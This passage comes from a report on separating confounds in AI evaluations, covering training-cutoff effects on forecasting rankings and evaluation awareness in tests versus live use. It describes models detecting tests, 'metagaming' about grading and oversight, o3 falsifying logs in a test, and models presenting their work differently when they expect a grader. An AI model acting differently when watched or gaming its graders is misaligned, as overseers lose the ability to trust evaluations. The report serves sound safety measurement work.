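Models with different cutoffs can also be compared on the same questions. The models Zhang and colleagues tested included DeepSeek-R1, with a cutoff of October 2023, and a later version, with a cutoff of July 2024. Only the later version could have been trained on papers from the months in between. If it outperformed the earlier version by more on those papers than on older or newer ones, recall would be a likely reason. Changes in the questions' difficulty should affect both versions, though not always equally.

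Different training cutoffs can also distort model rankings. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on 208 forecasting questions, some of which had been settled before a model's training data ended. Accuracy was 5 to 26 points higher on those questions. When the ranking used only the 94 questions settled after every model's cutoff, Claude Opus fell from second to ninth and the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14th to sixth. Some of that movement is probably noise, since a ranking based on 94 questions is less stable than one based on 208.

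### From tests to live use

The shift from pre-release testing to live use can also separate two factors. A model that behaves well in a safety test may be responding to the task or to signs that it is being tested. Most of those signs disappear in live use, but unfortunately the users, tasks and software usually change as well.

Laboratories have mostly compared how often models show evaluation awareness, meaning signs in their reasoning or activations that they have identified a test. OpenAI's comparison is the most detailed. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 could label tests as tests almost perfectly when asked. They also searched its written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) looked for signs of evaluation awareness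 that Claude models did not put into words.

| Study | Sign | Tests | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Written statement of being in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment-test runs | 0.018% |
| Williams and colleagues | Metagaming | 61.9% to 76.0% of alignment-test runs | 0.12% |
| Anthropic | Unwritten signs of a test | 16% in a test of destructive actions, 26% in a coding benchmark | Under 1% |

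Anthropic's method uses two extra copies of the model. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Anthropic warns that the texts can be wrong and sometimes contain invented details. The comparison also mixes different kinds of work, because both tests involved coding, while the live sample came from users of the claude.ai website.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, also found that metagaming was rare in live use. After manual review, they confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of conversations from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding tool. They caution against comparing rates between models, and these two rates also have different units, since a conversation can contain many replies.

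The gap can be small. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that in most safety tests, the Beam model mentioned being in a test about as often as it did when responding to deployment prompts. The exception was a test with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. In that test, Beam sometimes wrote that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which would also be a reasonable response to a real attacker.

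#### Separating the task from the setting

Williams and colleagues replayed live conversations in a test system, which changed the software but kept the users' messages the same. When GPT-5.2 answered its own users' stored messages again, all three measures stayed within a factor of 2.6 of the live rates. Most of the large gap between tests and live use therefore probably came from the content and format of the tests.

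The model's explanations for its labels are consistent with this, since it mostly cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The live conversations it wrongly labelled as tests were largely from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Its labels therefore seem to track the form of the request, which tests and some real conversations share.

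*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates the effects of setting and task more directly. The institute summarised tasks from its own staff's use of the coding tool Claude Code and ran them in its test environment. This gives three sets of runs: real tasks in the real setting, real tasks in the test setting, and test tasks in the test setting. Suppose a model shows evaluation awareness in 1%, 6% and 20% of these runs. The setting then accounts for 5 points of the gap and the tasks for 14, much as the Michigan hospital split a loss of AUROC between infrastructure and time. This split may be inaccurate if the summaries omit details that made a task look real.

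Telling a model that it is in live use is a poor substitute for real conversations. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still indicated 15% to 55% of the time that they were in an evaluation. The style of the prompts apparently outweighed the instruction.

Conditions in live use also change over time. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during this time, so changes in users' requests may explain only part of the variation. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Users also choose which model they talk to,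 which makes the models even harder to compare.

#### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Evaluation awareness doesn't have to affect what a model does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its training. In one test of power-seeking, the model reasoned about oversight more as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change. In another test, which gave the model a reason to falsify a log, such reasoning (metagaming) fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between a late stage of that training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing it down.

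Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that in some coding exercises used for training, the model's activations often contained signs that it expected a grader. Anthropic found few such signs in transcripts of its own staff's coding work. In a controlled test, researchers steered the activations away from directions associated with graders while the model worked on the training exercises. With steering, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions.

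This is good evidence that the habits depended partly on the expectation of a grader. In a second experiment, the researchers made the training prompts more like real use by including more realistic requests and parts of the software that real users have. The same habits became less common, but the signs of expecting a grader decreased only modestly, so other features of the prompts must have mattered too. Anthropic ran these experiments on a different version of the model from the one it released, and the effects were mainly on how the model presented its work. Suppressing the expectation of a grader caused no severe increase in misaligned behaviour.
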